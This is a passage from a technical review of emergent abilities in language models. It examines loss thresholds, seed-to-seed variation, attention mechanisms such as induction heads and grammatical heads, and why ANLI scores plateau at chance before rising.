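On eight tests, scores improved from the start. On the other four (MMLU, a Chinese exam called C-Eval, and maths word problems in English and in Chinese), all three models stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, then improved gradually. A loss of 2.2 corresponds to a typical probability of about 11% for the correct next token, and a loss of 2.0 to about 14%, so a modest improvement in prediction can accompany a clear change in test scores.

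Du and colleagues also trained 28 smaller models on 33 billion to 500 billion tokens each. These were finished models, with the learning rate fully lowered by the end of each run. They all stayed close to chance on the same four tests and followed the same kind of curve as the larger models on the other eight.

The researchers describe an emergent ability with a simple rule. On a scale where chance is zero,

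score = f(L) if L < η, and 0 otherwise,

where L is the loss, η is the threshold, and f rises as the loss falls. This also explains why an ability can seem to appear at a particular model size. With a fixed amount of training text, loss falls with the number of parameters N roughly as

L(N) = L∞ + (N₀/N)^α,

where L∞ is the lowest loss that larger models could approach, and N₀ and α are constants. The loss reaches η at

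N = N₀ (η − L∞)^(−1/α).

Smaller models score at chance and larger ones do better. With more training text, a smaller model could reach the same loss as a larger one, so the threshold would move to a smaller size. Some forecasting methods rely on this relationship.

The rule allows f to start at zero and rise slowly, as it appears to do in the results. The results are good evidence for a plateau and a clear onset, but not for a sudden jump at the onset.

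Du and colleagues checked whether accuracy had hidden earlier progress on MMLU and C-Eval by measuring the average probability that a model gave to the correct option. This probability also stayed at chance until the loss reached the threshold. The check is fairly strong, because a model that ignores the question averages 0.25 on a balanced four-option test, whichever letter it favours. The Brier score improved earlier, but only towards 0.75, the score for giving each option equal probability.

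Du and colleagues apply the same reasoning to the LaMDA results that Schaeffer and colleagues used against emergence, and calculate that only the largest model did better than guessing on the four tasks with smooth Brier scores. For this calculation they assume, based on the values, that Schaeffer and colleagues divided the scores by the number of options.

Their results also suggest that answer format doesn't fully explain the MMLU plateau. Scores on RACE, a school reading test, improved from the start even though it used a similar multiple-choice prompt. Du and colleagues think the difference is that MMLU is harder.

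They did not test ANLI. The English test in their "commonsense natural language inference" category is HellaSwag, in which the model picks the best continuation of a text. We also can't apply the threshold of 2.2 to the 70-billion-parameter run, because loss depends on the training text and on how the model divides text into tokens. ANLI might also have a threshold, but finding its value would require new measurements.

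### Same design, different seeds

Du and colleagues trained each of their models once because of the cost. Zhao and colleagues used much smaller models, which let them train hundreds.

In one experiment, small models learned to add numbers of up to 35 digits and were then tested on 40-digit numbers. The researchers trained 200 models of each size with different seeds. The smallest models all failed. At three layers, or at two attention heads per layer, the scores abruptly split into a high group and a low group. At larger sizes, more of the runs fell into the high group.

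The typical run therefore jumped from failure to success at some model size, while the average score rose more gradually. Some runs succeeded at sizes where the typical run still failed, so researchers with only one model per size would probably overestimate how large a model needs to be.

Single runs can be misleading in the earlier example, where successful runs score 50% on ANLI and the others score 33%. Suppose the chance of success at five increasing model sizes is 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%. Someone who trains one model of each size has a 57% chance of seeing one clean jump and a 41% chance of seeing the score drop at least once as size increases. In the remaining 2% of cases, all five models succeed or all fail.

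Zhao and colleagues found a similar split on MMLU, using Qwen2.5, a family of pretrained models from Alibaba. They reset the last attention layer and the output layer to random values, then continued training on a mix of news and MMLU questions. They ran the 0.5-billion-parameter model 80 times on each mix. When MMLU questions made up 5% of the mix, most runs scored near zero. At 10%, some runs scored near zero and others at least 25%. Above 20%, all runs scored around 25% or higher. A 1.5-billion-parameter model reached those scores in all its runs when MMLU questions made up only 10% of the mix.

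A score near zero on a four-option test means the model failed to give a valid answer, since guessing would earn 25%. Much of this split therefore reflects whether a model learned the answer format. On ANLI, evaluators usually compare only the permitted answers, so a model that hadn't learned the format would score about 33%, the same as one that had learned it but couldn't do the inference.

The loss on MMLU answers also formed separate groups, so the split was not just an effect of right-or-wrong scoring. A statistical test rejected a single peak in that loss (p < 0.001), but the training loss of the 80 runs had one smooth peak.

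Larger models are not always more consistent across training runs. In another experiment, models learned to turn statements into questions from examples that fitted two different grammatical rules. With three layers, most runs scored around 70% on sentences that distinguished the rules. With six layers, most scored 100%, but some scored 0% because they had learned the wrong rule.

### How far the two results conflict

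Both studies indicate that a jump in a single run can be real and can still appear under a continuous score. They differ on whether pretraining loss determines the score. Du and colleagues conclude that models with the same loss perform equally well if they share training text and design. Zhao and colleagues found runs with similar training losses but very different MMLU scores, so loss can't fully explain the score, at least near a threshold.

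Du and colleagues had too few runs to detect occasional failures. If three runs all succeed, the true failure rate could still be as high as 63% at the usual 95% confidence level. However, their three models began to improve at about the same loss despite their different sizes. If chance had shifted the onset much, the models would probably have begun to improve at clearly different losses.

The conflict may be limited to a narrow range around the threshold. Zhao and colleagues found the MMLU split only when the model was small or saw few MMLU questions, and the 6-billion and 32-billion-parameter models in the other study trained well past that stage. Loss may determine roughly when a model can learn a skill, while luck determines how soon afterwards a particular run learns it. Neither study tests this. Zhao and colleagues compared runs at the end of training rather than comparing when each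 one improved.

The ten runs by Madaan and colleagues suggest that such splits are uncommon on tests where scores rise smoothly. If one of ten models had scored 17 points below the rest, the standard deviation would have been 5.4 points. At the final checkpoint, the actual standard deviation was 0.87 points on ARC-Challenge and 0.51 on SIQA. A run whose scores lagged only briefly would be harder to spot, because the standard deviations for earlier checkpoints are averages over the whole of training.

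For ANLI, the clearest test would be to repeat the 70-billion-parameter run with a new seed. If loss determines the score, the second run should also start to improve at around 250 billion tokens, since runs that differ only in their seed have similar losses. If luck matters more, it could improve much earlier or later. Reaching 250 billion tokens would take about 10²³ operations per run. Another option would be to restart several times from a checkpoint at 200 billion tokens, with the remaining text in a different order each time. Training each copy to 350 billion tokens would take less than half the compute of a run from scratch, but would not reveal differences that arise earlier in training.

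## Does a change inside the model accompany the jump?

A jump that recurs in a second training run still needs an explanation. If the model learned something abruptly, some structure inside it should change when the jump begins or just before. Researchers have looked mostly at attention because they can examine how it works directly from a checkpoint.

### How attention works

Most language models are transformers, which process text in layers. Each layer has several attention heads, and each head lets a token collect information from other tokens. For token i, a head gives every token j a weight a between 0 and 1, with the weights adding up to 1. It then computes

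output(i) = Σ a(i, j) v(j),

where v(j) is a list of numbers computed from token j. The weights come from comparing a "query" computed from token i with a "key" computed from token j, and a closer match means a higher weight. In models that write text from left to right, a token can collect information only from itself and earlier tokens.

A head's attention pattern is its full set of weights for a text. In the ANLI item about the motorcyclist, a useful head might link "Lamppost" in the hypothesis to the lamppost in the news report. But a sensible pattern doesn't show that the model relies on it, since later layers might not use what the head collects. To test whether it does, researchers have to change the pattern and see whether the ability changes too.

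### Grammar in BERT

In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) did this for grammar. They trained BERT-Base, a 12-layer model that learns by filling in hidden words, three times, each with a different random seed. In a trained BERT, some attention heads link words that are grammatically related, such as a verb and its object. They found the best head for each type of grammatical relation and measured how often its strongest link pointed to the right word.

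In all three runs, the training loss dropped steeply between about 20,000 and 30,000 steps, or roughly 2.6 to 3.9 billion tokens. The attention score rose sharply at the start of this drop and then levelled off. Soon afterwards, while the loss was still falling, the models abruptly improved on BLiMP, a grammar test made of sentence pairs. In one pair, the model should assign a higher probability to "These patients do respect themselves" than to the same sentence ending in "himself".

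Chen and colleagues still saw clear jumps when they replaced right-or-wrong scoring with the attention weight on the correct word and the relative probability of the correct sentence, so the jumps were not an effect of that scoring. The jumps also remained when they plotted the results against how far the parameters had moved instead of the number of training steps.

So far, the evidence shows only that the two changes happen at the same time. Across 25 fully trained BERT models with different seeds, those with more grammatical attention did not do better on BLiMP. This seemed to count against a causal link, but all 25 had developed the structure and their BLiMP scores were very similar, so the comparison could not show what happens to a model without it.

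To find out, the researchers added a term to the training loss:

new loss = usual loss + λ × (attention between grammatically related words).

A positive λ penalizes the structure and a negative λ rewards it. The table shows averages over three seeds, multiplied by 100. Random guessing scores 50 on BLiMP. The researchers fine-tuned each model on GLUE, a collection of language tasks.

| Grammatical attention | BLiMP, 100,000 steps | BLiMP, 300,000 steps | GLUE, 100,000 steps | GLUE, 300,000 steps |
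|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 74 | 75 | 74 | 74 |
| Suppressed throughout | 67 | 62 | 69 | 73 |
| Promoted throughout | 74 | 77 | 59 | 63 |
| Suppressed for 3,000 steps only | 75 | 76 | 74 | 75 |

Suppressing the structure lowered the BLiMP score and removed its clear jump. When the researchers shifted the time the structure appeared, the jump in grammatical ability still came after it. This is good evidence that the structure, or something closely tied to it, helps cause the ability. Chen and colleagues call the structure necessary for complex grammar, which seems a little strong because the suppressed models still scored well above chance.

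The penalty may have affected more than grammar. Grammatically related words are often close together, and the suppressed models attended less to nearby words in general. A second penalty, on attention between words that are equally close but grammatically unrelated, would help separate the two effects.

Suppression also led the models to learn something else. Their loss dropped early, at around 6,000 steps, apparently because they had begun to use more distant words. The grammatical structure still formed if the researchers lifted the penalty before this drop, but the usual spike never came if they waited much longer. Lifting the penalty during the drop produced the worst models. A model can therefore miss a transition because of what it learned earlier, which may be one reason that results vary between random seeds.

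### The inference tasks in GLUE

Four of the nine GLUE tasks that the researchers plotted involve inference. MNLI, the closest to ANLI, uses the same three labels. RTE has two labels. In QNLI, the model decides whether a sentence contains the answer to a question, and in WNLI, it decides what a pronoun refers to. Performance on most, but not all, of the nine tasks improved suddenly when the grammatical structure appeared.

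Plotted MNLI accuracy ranges from roughly 70% to 80%, so even the weakest checkpoint shown was far above the 33% chance level after fine-tuning. RTE scores stayed between about 50% and 57%, close to chance for two labels. Neither task shows the long plateau at chance followed by a large rise that appears on ANLI.

Suppressing the structure also did less lasting damage to GLUE scores than to BLiMP scores. The suppressed models were five points behind on GLUE after 100,000 steps but only one point behind after 300,000. Promoting the structure lowered the GLUE score by 15 points after 100,000 steps. Grammatical attention may help a model reach a good score sooner, but these averages suggest that a model can come close to that score without it, and that promoting it doesn't improve inference.

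Fine-tuning shows what a checkpoint can learn from thousands of labelled examples, while ANLI scores for base models depend on what the model can already do with a prompt. The fine-tuned score could therefore jump at a checkpoint where the prompted score is still flat.

### Induction heads

The best-known internal change in models like GPT-3 is the appearance of induction heads, which copy from earlier text. If a story has mentioned "the Dursleys" and now reaches "the Durs", an induction head finds the earlier "Durs" and makes "leys" more probable. This takes two heads in different layers. The first adds information about the previous token to each token, and the second uses that information to find what followed "Durs" last time.

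In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) followed 34 models of up to 13 billion parameters, with one training run each. In every model with more than one layer, induction heads formed abruptly early in training, typically between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens. As the heads formed, the models became much better at using earlier text in the same window. Before this change, the log-probability of the correct token was less than 0.15 higher at the 500th position in a text than at the 50th. Afterwards the gap was about 0.4, which means the correct token was about 1.5 times as probable at the 500th position as at the 50th.

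A normal one-layer model can't form induction heads, so the researchers also altered the design to let each token's key include part of the previous token's key. With this change, one-layer models showed the improvement, and models with two or more layers showed it earlier in training. In small models with only attention layers, switching off the induction heads removed almost all of the benefit the models got from earlier text.

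For their largest models, Olsson and colleagues had no such switching-off tests and only about 15 checkpoints per run. They called that evidence correlational and suggested that other mechanisms requiring several layers might form at the same time.

Their measure also differs from the few-shot accuracy that matters for ANLI. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) tested 12 models with up to 7 billion parameters on tasks with ten solved examples in the prompt. They compared induction heads with function-vector heads, which carry information about what the task is. To find the function-vector heads, they scrambled the answers in the examples, then restored one head's usual output for the task and checked whether the correct answer became more probable.

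Switching off function-vector heads greatly lowered few-shot accuracy. In models above 1 billion parameters, switching off induction heads lowered accuracy about as little as switching off random heads, as long as the strongest function-vector heads stayed on. Earlier studies probably overestimated the importance of induction heads because some heads function as both types.

In the Pythia models, induction heads appeared at around step 1,000, about when few-shot accuracy began to rise. Function-vector heads appeared at around step 16,000 and strengthened gradually until the end of training. Many of these had started out as induction heads, so Yin and Steinhardt suggest that the simpler mechanism helps the model learn the more complex one.

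A later experiment suggests that few-shot ability can develop without the sudden formation of induction heads that usually accompanies it. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, trained a 1-billion-parameter model without counting its errors on tokens that it could predict by copying, which made up 32% of the text. The model showed no abrupt change in attention, and its accuracy at repeating random sequences ended up 66% lower than an ordinary model's. Yet it averaged 19.5% on 34 few-shot tasks that can't be solved simply by copying a passage from the prompt, compared with 20.6% for the ordinary model. When the examples never contained the right answer, it scored 22.1%, against the ordinary model's 15.1%. A comparison of two 2.8-billion-parameter models showed similar trends.

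Copying mattered much more on three tasks that asked about whole sentences. The ordinary model averaged 39.2% on them and the altered model 9.4%. When Şahin and colleagues removed prompt examples that had the same answer as the question, the ordinary model's average fell to 4.7% and the altered model's rose to 18.1%. Most of the ordinary model's original score had apparently come from repeating answers in the prompt.

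On ANLI, repeating an answer can't raise accuracy much above chance, because the labels are balanced and evaluators compare only the permitted answers. But repetition could help keep accuracy at chance by making the model favour one label. Madaan and colleagues used the same four examples at every checkpoint, and four examples can't represent three labels equally, so a model that copies labels from them would have a lasting bias to overcome before its accuracy could rise.

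### Attention patterns across ten seeds

In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (June 2026), Baherwani, Chen and colleagues combined repeated training runs with a causal test. They used Pythia models with 14 million to 410 million parameters and ten seeds per size. The models had to copy a sequence, complete a word that had appeared earlier, continue a numbered list, and work out which of two people a sentence refers to. In the last task, for example, the model has to name Mary as the recipient of something John gives away.

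Each task was a single prompt. The researchers counted a model as having the ability once it ranked the correct next token as most probable. On the copying task, all ten models with 160 million and 410 million parameters succeeded, while some smaller ones never did. Larger models also learned earlier on average, but the timing varied widely between seeds. This extends Zhao and colleagues' finding that success at a given size can depend on the seed.

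The probability of the correct token stayed very low for a long time, then rose sharply between two neighbouring checkpoints, which are mostly 1,000 steps apart. Probability is continuous, so a right-or-wrong cutoff can't explain the rise. However, probability can still exaggerate a jump. If the log-odds of the correct token rose steadily from −6 to +6, its probability would stay below 5% for the first quarter of the climb and above 95% for the last quarter. A plot of the margin would better show how abrupt the learning was.

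For the causal test, Baherwani and colleagues ran the checkpoint just after the jump on the prompt and recorded its attention patterns. Then they ran the checkpoint just before the jump on the same prompt, replaced one head's pattern with the one from the later checkpoint, and measured how much more probable the correct token became. After trying every head, they replaced the patterns of the 16 most helpful heads together, which gave the earlier checkpoint most of the later one's ability.

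The 16 heads are about 4% of the 384 in the 410-million-parameter model. The result is stronger evidence than timing alone, because it shows that the earlier checkpoint could already do the rest of the task once it had the right attention patterns.

But these tasks make the test unusually easy to pass. In the example with John and Mary, the answer is a word in the prompt, and the new pattern shifts attention from "John" to "Mary". Copying that pattern into the earlier checkpoint nearly gives it the answer. The later checkpoint may also have needed changes in the layers before those heads to determine which word they attend to.

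The researchers also selected the 16 heads using the same prompt on which they measured the effect. In the 410-million-parameter models, two different copying prompts shared an average of 6 of their 16 heads, compared with 1 or 2 expected by chance. The overlap ranged from 2 to 10 depending on the seed. Models also learned to solve different prompts at different times, even within one task, so scores on a test with many prompts could rise gradually even if the model learned each prompt abruptly.

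Separate experiments show more directly that attention can hold back learning. In one, small transformers saw 16 random bits and had to produce 16 more. Each new bit depended on whether three particular input bits contained an odd number of ones. There are 560 possible sets of three, and the model had to find the right set for each output. The loss stayed flat for long stretches and dropped whenever the model found a correct set. In the drop the researchers examined closely, two heads focused on the right bits at the same moment.

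Nudging attention towards the correct bits from the start removed the plateaus. In a harder version with eight relevant bits, ordinary training made almost no progress in 10,000 steps, while a model with the nudge learned the task in under 1,000. In another task, longer inputs made the plateaus longer, and the same kind of nudge removed that effect.

These results suggest a different cause of abrupt learning than the percolation model does, which attributes it to links in the training text. They may not apply to ANLI, since the researchers had to know the correct attention pattern to nudge the model toward it. Nobody knows what pattern a model needs to tell whether a passage supports a statement, or whether a single such pattern exists.

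### How far this reaches towards ANLI

The known internal changes happen much earlier than the one rise on ANLI that researchers have located within a training run.

| Change | Model | Approximate training tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Induction heads appear | Pythia models | 2 billion |
| Induction heads appear | Models studied by Olsson and colleagues | 2.5–5 billion |
| Attention begins to follow grammar | BERT-Base | 2.6 billion |
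| Function-vector heads appear | Pythia models | 34 billion, then gradual growth |
| ANLI score begins to rise | 70-billion-parameter model | 250 billion |

Token counts from different models are only roughly comparable. But larger models tend to learn earlier, so a 70-billion-parameter model probably had induction heads long before its ANLI score rose. Induction heads might be necessary for the rise, but their formation is unlikely to have triggered it. Function-vector heads are a better candidate because they keep strengthening, and they could help a model use the examples in an ANLI prompt.

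The closest work on inference concerns syllogisms, such as "all A are B, all B are C, so all A are C". *Reasoning Circuits in Language Models* (2024) traced how a model completes them and found that one important attention head depended on four earlier induction heads. Syllogisms repeat their terms exactly, which suits a copying mechanism. But ANLI hypotheses often paraphrase the passage or rely on outside knowledge, such as the fact that lampposts don't move.

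No published study appears to examine what changes inside a model when its ANLI score begins to rise. The causal evidence comes from small models, or from tasks much simpler than ANLI. Baherwani and colleagues leave open whether their results apply to larger models and more sophisticated abilities.

### An experiment on ANLI

OLMo 3 7B would be a suitable model because its checkpoints are public. Researchers would first plot its accuracy and corrected margins throughout training, then choose one checkpoint at chance and another clearly above it, perhaps at 45%. The two checkpoints may have to be far apart if accuracy rises gradually.

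Researchers could then copy attention patterns from the later checkpoint into the earlier one, as in the Pythia study. To avoid choosing heads that help only by luck, they should select the heads on the development set and measure the effect on the 1,200 test items. A rise in accuracy from 33% to 40%, for example, would be much larger than sampling error.

If the prompt lists "true", "false" and "neither", or includes solved examples, a copied pattern could point to the right answer word. Running the test again with a prompt that doesn't contain the answer words would rule this out. As a control, the researchers should also copy the patterns of the same number of randomly chosen heads. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) used this control on a different task. It also used a second control, which took the replacement activity from a prompt with the same rule but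 different words. For ANLI, this could be another item with the same label and length.

| Effect of copying the patterns | Likely meaning |
|---|---|
| Accuracy rises with both prompts, and more than in the controls | The earlier checkpoint lacked the right attention patterns for judging the items |
| Accuracy rises only when the prompt contains the answer words | The patterns mainly help the model pick an answer word |
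| Random heads help just as much | The chosen heads have no special role |
| Accuracy doesn't rise | The important change is probably outside attention, or needs several parts to change together |

A head's role can also change during training. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) found that first-layer heads in a small transformer contributed directly to the output early in training, but that removing this contribution at the end lowered accuracy by only 0.01 points. Researchers should therefore repeat the ANLI test with several pairs of checkpoints.

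Even a clear result would show only what the earlier checkpoint lacked. To test whether the patterns cause the rise during training, researchers would have to restart several copies of the model from a checkpoint before the rise begins. They would penalize the patterns in some copies, as in the BERT study, apply an equally strong penalty to unrelated heads in others, and train the rest with no penalty. If ANLI scores stayed flat only in the first group, and its pretraining loss fell about as fast as in the other groups, the patterns would very likely be part of the cause.

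Training one copy for another 100 billion tokens would take about 4.2 × 10²¹ operations. Researchers could train 25 copies, enough for several random data orders in each group, with about as much compute as it takes to train the 70-billion-parameter model once to the onset of its jump.

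## Are different kinds of ANLI item learned at different times?

If a language model learned to handle dates at one point in training and pronouns at another, its ANLI score could rise in several steps. A linguist has sorted the development items by the kind of inference they require, so researchers could plot a learning curve for each kind, but no published study appears to have done so. The available evidence comes from finished models and from training runs on other tasks.

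### Types of inference in ANLI

Williams, Thrush and Kiela (2020) report in *ANLIzing the Adversarial Natural Language Inference Dataset* that one expert spent several hundred hours labelling all 3,200 development items with a scheme of 40 tags for kinds of inference. A tag applies only if a person would need that kind of inference to reach the answer, so a date in the passage doesn't make an item numerical unless the answer depends on it.

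The table gives the five main types, the share of items in each round that need them, and the average probability that ALBERT-XXLarge assigned to the correct label across all rounds. ALBERT, a successor to BERT, did best of the eight models in the 2022 version of the study. It had been trained on ANLI and three other inference datasets.

| Type | Examples of what it covers | Round 1 (%) | Round 2 (%) | Round 3 (%) | ALBERT, correct label (%) |
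|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical | Dates, ages, counting | 40.8 | 38.5 | 20.3 | 64 |
| Basic | Negation, comparison, idioms | 31.4 | 41.2 | 50.2 | 63 |
| Reference | Pronouns, names, family relations | 24.5 | 29.4 | 27.5 | 61 |
| Tricky | Word order, implied meaning, wordplay | 29.5 | 29.1 | 25.6 | 56 |
| Reasoning | Outside facts, plausibility | 58.4 | 62.7 | 63.9 | 61 |

The shares for each round add up to nearly 200%, so an average item needs about two types of inference. In one item, the passage describes a 2004 remake of the 1978 film *Toolbox Murders*, and the hypothesis says that *Toolbox Murders* is both 41 and 15 years old. To label it as entailment, a reader has to know that the year is 2019, do two subtractions and notice that the title refers to two films.

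Numerical items became rarer partly because the later models had trained on earlier rounds and were harder to fool with numbers, and partly because round 3 added new sources. About 40% of items from Wikipedia are numerical, compared with only 4% of those from fiction.

In the averages reported by Williams and colleagues, only ALBERT scores lowest on tricky items. RoBERTa, BART and XLNet score lowest on reference items, and ELECTRA on reasoning items. Williams and colleagues nevertheless call tricky items the hardest type for all models. All five models do best on numerical items, largely because these are most common in round 1, the easiest round. Within round 3, ALBERT's averages range only from 52% on tricky items to 57% on basic ones. That round has about 300 tricky items, so the standard error of the tricky average could be almost 3 points.

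Narrower types are more informative. Outside facts, coreference (working out which words refer to the same thing), negation and changes in word order stayed hard even though they are common, so a lack of training examples is unlikely to be the reason. Counting, ages, idioms and implied meanings were also hard, but they are rarer. Some rare types, such as wordplay and inferences from names, were easier than their frequency would suggest.

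The types are not sharply defined, however. A second expert relabelled 300 items and agreed with the first 72% of the time on the main types. Williams and colleagues compare this with a chance rate of 50%, but two people applying the main tags at random, as often as the first expert did, would agree about 60% of the time. Agreement on the narrower tags was 91%, but two people who each put a tag on a random 5% of items would agree on 90% of items, mostly because neither used the tag.

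These results also come from finished models that had trained on thousands of ANLI items. The item types that are hard for those models aren't necessarily the ones a base model learns late.

### The quantization model

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, explain how a model could learn skills abruptly while its overall loss fell smoothly. They assume that predicting text requires many separate skills, which they call quanta, and that a model either has a skill or lacks it. Some skills help with more tokens than others, and the model learns the most useful ones first.

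They also assume that usefulness follows a power law. If k is a skill's place in the order, the share of tokens it helps with is

p(k) ∝ k^−(α+1).

Suppose the loss is a on tokens whose skill the model has, and b on the others. After the model has learned the first n skills, its average loss is

L(n) = a + (b − a) × (sum of p(k) over all k > n) ≈ a + C n^−α,

where C is a constant. Each new skill removes a little less loss than the one before, and the individual drops merge into a smooth curve.

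Michaud and colleagues first tested the idea on an artificial problem with 500 subtasks. In each subtask, a small network had to tell whether three particular bits out of 100 contained an odd number of ones. Some subtasks came up far more often than others, following a power law. The loss on each subtask stayed flat and then dropped, at different times for different subtasks, and the total loss fell smoothly, as the theory predicts.

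Michaud and colleagues compared Pythia models of different sizes on about 10 million tokens of real text. For some tokens the loss dropped at one model size, but for most it improved at several sizes. If the quantization model is right, this means most predictions draw on several skills. It could also mean that learning is gradual. Michaud and colleagues say their riskiest assumption is probably that everything a model learns is discrete. They had one training run per size, so some of the sharp drops could be noise.

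They also searched for the skills directly. They grouped 10,000 tokens by how similarly each one would adjust the smallest model's parameters, assuming that tokens relying on the same skill would push the parameters in the same direction. Many groups made sense, such as one for continuing a numbered sequence. Group sizes fell off with an exponent of about −1.24, where the theory predicted −1.08. The uncertainty is at least 0.2, so the result is compatible with the theory but does not strongly support it.

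The theory roughly predicts how far apart in training a model learns a benchmark's skills, based on how far apart they come in the order. If the training needed for a skill is proportional to 1/p(k), and α is the 0.083 that Michaud and colleagues measured across Pythia sizes, a skill twice as far down the order takes about 2.1 times as much training.

Suppose the 70-billion-parameter model that Madaan and colleagues trained had learned its first large group of ANLI items at 250 billion tokens. It would then have learned a group twice as far down the learning order at about 530 billion tokens and one four times as far down at about 1.1 trillion, all within its 2-trillion-token training run. These figures only illustrate how far apart the steps could be, since nobody knows where ANLI's skills come in that order.

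*Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) proposes a different timetable, called the Domino model, in which a network starts learning some skills only after it has learned others. The number of learned skills then grows in proportion to training time, so a skill twice as far down the order is learned after exactly twice as much training. With α as small as 0.083, the two timetables are too similar to distinguish with an ANLI curve.

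### Large and small skill groups

The number of skill groups decides whether anyone could see the steps. Suppose a model answers 90% of the items in a group correctly once it has learned the group, and guesses on everything else. If L is the share of items it has learned,

accuracy = 0.9 L + (1 − L)/3.

If the model learns three groups, each containing 25% of the items, one after another, its score rises from 33% to 48%, 62% and then 76%. It doesn't learn the last quarter of the items. Each step is about 14 points, more than seven standard errors of the difference between two checkpoints on separate sets of 1,200 items. The steps would be obvious, provided the model learned each group quickly and then paused before the next.

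If the same 75% of items form twenty groups instead, each group has 45 items, and learning it adds 2.1 points. That is well below the 3.8 points needed to tell two checkpoints apart on separate sets of items. On a chart, the twenty steps would look like a noisy climb from 33% to 76%.

Comparing answers to the same items helps only if the model's other answers are stable. When the model learns one of the small groups, it gets about 27 items right that it had missed, and misses one or two that it had right. By McNemar's test, the gain would be almost five standard errors if nothing else changed, but about two if a tenth of the remaining items also switched at random between right and wrong.

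Knowing in advance which items belong together would help much more. Accuracy on the 45 items in the group would rise from 33% to 90%, or about eight standard errors, so a curve for that group could show a step that the whole test can't reliably detect.

Few of the types in ANLI look large enough to produce a visible step alone. Coreference is among the largest of the narrower types, at about 26% of round 3. If a model learned coreference all at once, and those items needed no other skill, accuracy would rise by about 15 points. But most items also need a second skill. If the model still lacked that skill for half of the coreference items, the step would shrink to about 7 points, and the rest of the gain would come later.

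### Adversarial selection and misleading cues

ANLI differs from most tests because its writers kept looking for items that a model got wrong. A model can get an item wrong by relying on a shallow cue, such as treating a hypothesis as true because it repeats words from the passage. ANLI therefore probably has an unusually large share of items where such cues lead to the wrong answer.

This could lengthen a plateau. Suppose a cue points to a wrong answer on 20% of items and is uninformative on the rest. A model that follows the cue gets all of the 20% wrong and guesses on the other 80%, so it scores 27%, almost 7 points below chance. If it also learned to answer another 12% of the items with 90% accuracy, its score would stay at 33% even though it had become better at inference. When it later stopped following the cue, its score would rise without any new skill.

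Nie and colleagues found that models can do worse than guessing. A RoBERTa model trained only on SNLI and MNLI scored 25.4% on the round 2 test set and 22.1% on round 3. In the example above, 22.1% would mean that cues misled the model on about a third of the items. BERT, which the writers tried to fool only in round 1, scored about 29% on both later rounds. That is three standard errors below chance, so some of the cues mislead more than one kind of model.

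Most of these cues seem to depend on the passage and hypothesis together, since the RoBERTa model trained only on SNLI and MNLI hypotheses scored close to chance on round 3. The effect may also vary between sets of items. A RoBERTa model trained on full SNLI and MNLI pairs scored 31.1%, only just below chance, on the round 3 development set, which Madaan and colleagues used for their training curves.

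It is less clear that base models pick up the same cues. RoBERTa and BERT learned them from hundreds of thousands of labelled pairs, which a base model hasn't seen in that form. If GPT-3's smaller versions had followed such cues, their scores should have fallen below chance, 33%, at some size, but all seven stayed at chance. Gains on some items could have cancelled losses on others at every size, but that would be unlikely across a hundredfold range of compute.

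### U-shaped progress on hard questions

Other tests show a pattern resembling this cancellation. In *U-Shaped and Inverted-U Scaling Behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wu and Lo (2025) tested 56 language models on MMLU and other multiple-choice tasks whose scores stay flat and then jump. They grouped the questions by difficulty and plotted each group separately.

As models got larger, their scores on the hardest questions fell and then rose, in a U-shaped curve. Scores on the easiest questions rose, fell and then rose again. Below a certain amount of compute, the two groups of scores moved in opposite directions and the overall score hardly changed. The overall score began to climb at about the point where scores on the easiest questions started their second rise. Wu and Lo found versions of this pattern on six tasks and use it to forecast jumps in performance.

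One hard MMLU question asks which way heat does not flow under the second law of thermodynamics. Smaller models gave an average probability of 29% to "hot to cold without external energy" and 18% to the correct answer, "cold to hot without external energy". The first answer would be right if the question were asked without the word "doesn't". Wu and Lo suggest that models learn an easier, distracting task before the real one, in this case matching the topic while ignoring the negation. Negation is also one of the item types that stayed hard on ANLI.

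The way they sorted the questions may exaggerate the pattern, because they defined difficulty by the scores of models below the jump and then plotted those same models. The score for a question is −(p − 1)², where p is the probability the model gives the correct answer among the options. A very small model that gives 25% to each of four options scores −0.56 on every question. Suppose a somewhat larger model puts 70% on one option and 10% on each of the others, but which option gets the 70% is unrelated to the correct answer. It scores −0.09 when that option is correct and −0.81 when it isn't. Sorting by these scores puts the first set of questions in the easy group and the second in the hard group, so the groups' curves move apart even though the model has learned nothing about the answers.

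Averaging over many models reduces this effect, unless the models are biased towards the same answers. Such a shared bias is itself a kind of misleading cue. Sorting the questions with half of the models and plotting the results from the other half would show how much of the pattern remains.

Wu and Lo did not test ANLI, and they say that some tasks with a jump may not follow the pattern. ANLI's adversarial selection should make it resemble their hard group, so its total score might be expected to dip before rising. No such dip appears in GPT-3's scores by size or in the description of the 70-billion-parameter run. Falling accuracy on some items could still cancel out rising accuracy on others. Researchers could check this by plotting a base model's accuracy separately on the items that a BERT model trained on SNLI and MNLI gets wrong and on those it gets right. If adversarial selection prolongs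 the plateau, accuracy on the first group should fall while accuracy on the second rises.

### Whether models learn skills in the same order

Skill groups would be more useful if different models learned them in the same order. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, tested for a shared order on 91 simple tasks, using public checkpoints of models with 410 million to 13 billion parameters from several families. Some tasks needed one operation, such as turning "run" into "running", while others needed several in sequence, such as turning "run" into "RUNNING". They counted a task as learned at the first checkpoint where the model's accuracy passed 80%.

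The models learned the tasks in a similar order. For each of 45 pairs of models, Liu and colleagues calculated a rank correlation, which is 1 if the two orders are the same and near 0 if they are unrelated. The average was 0.81, and the lowest was 0.64. The models learned copying first, followed by simple changes to text, finding facts in a passage and simple coreference. They learned multistep arithmetic and harder reasoning last. The models had trained on different text, so the shared order isn't just a result of identical data.

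The choice of tasks and the ranking method weaken the result as evidence about ANLI. The tasks ranged from copying letters to multistep arithmetic, and models agree on an order more easily when tasks differ so much in difficulty. ANLI's types are much closer in difficulty. Liu and colleagues also ranked all the tasks that a model never learned as tied for last, which would make two models that failed the same tasks look more alike.

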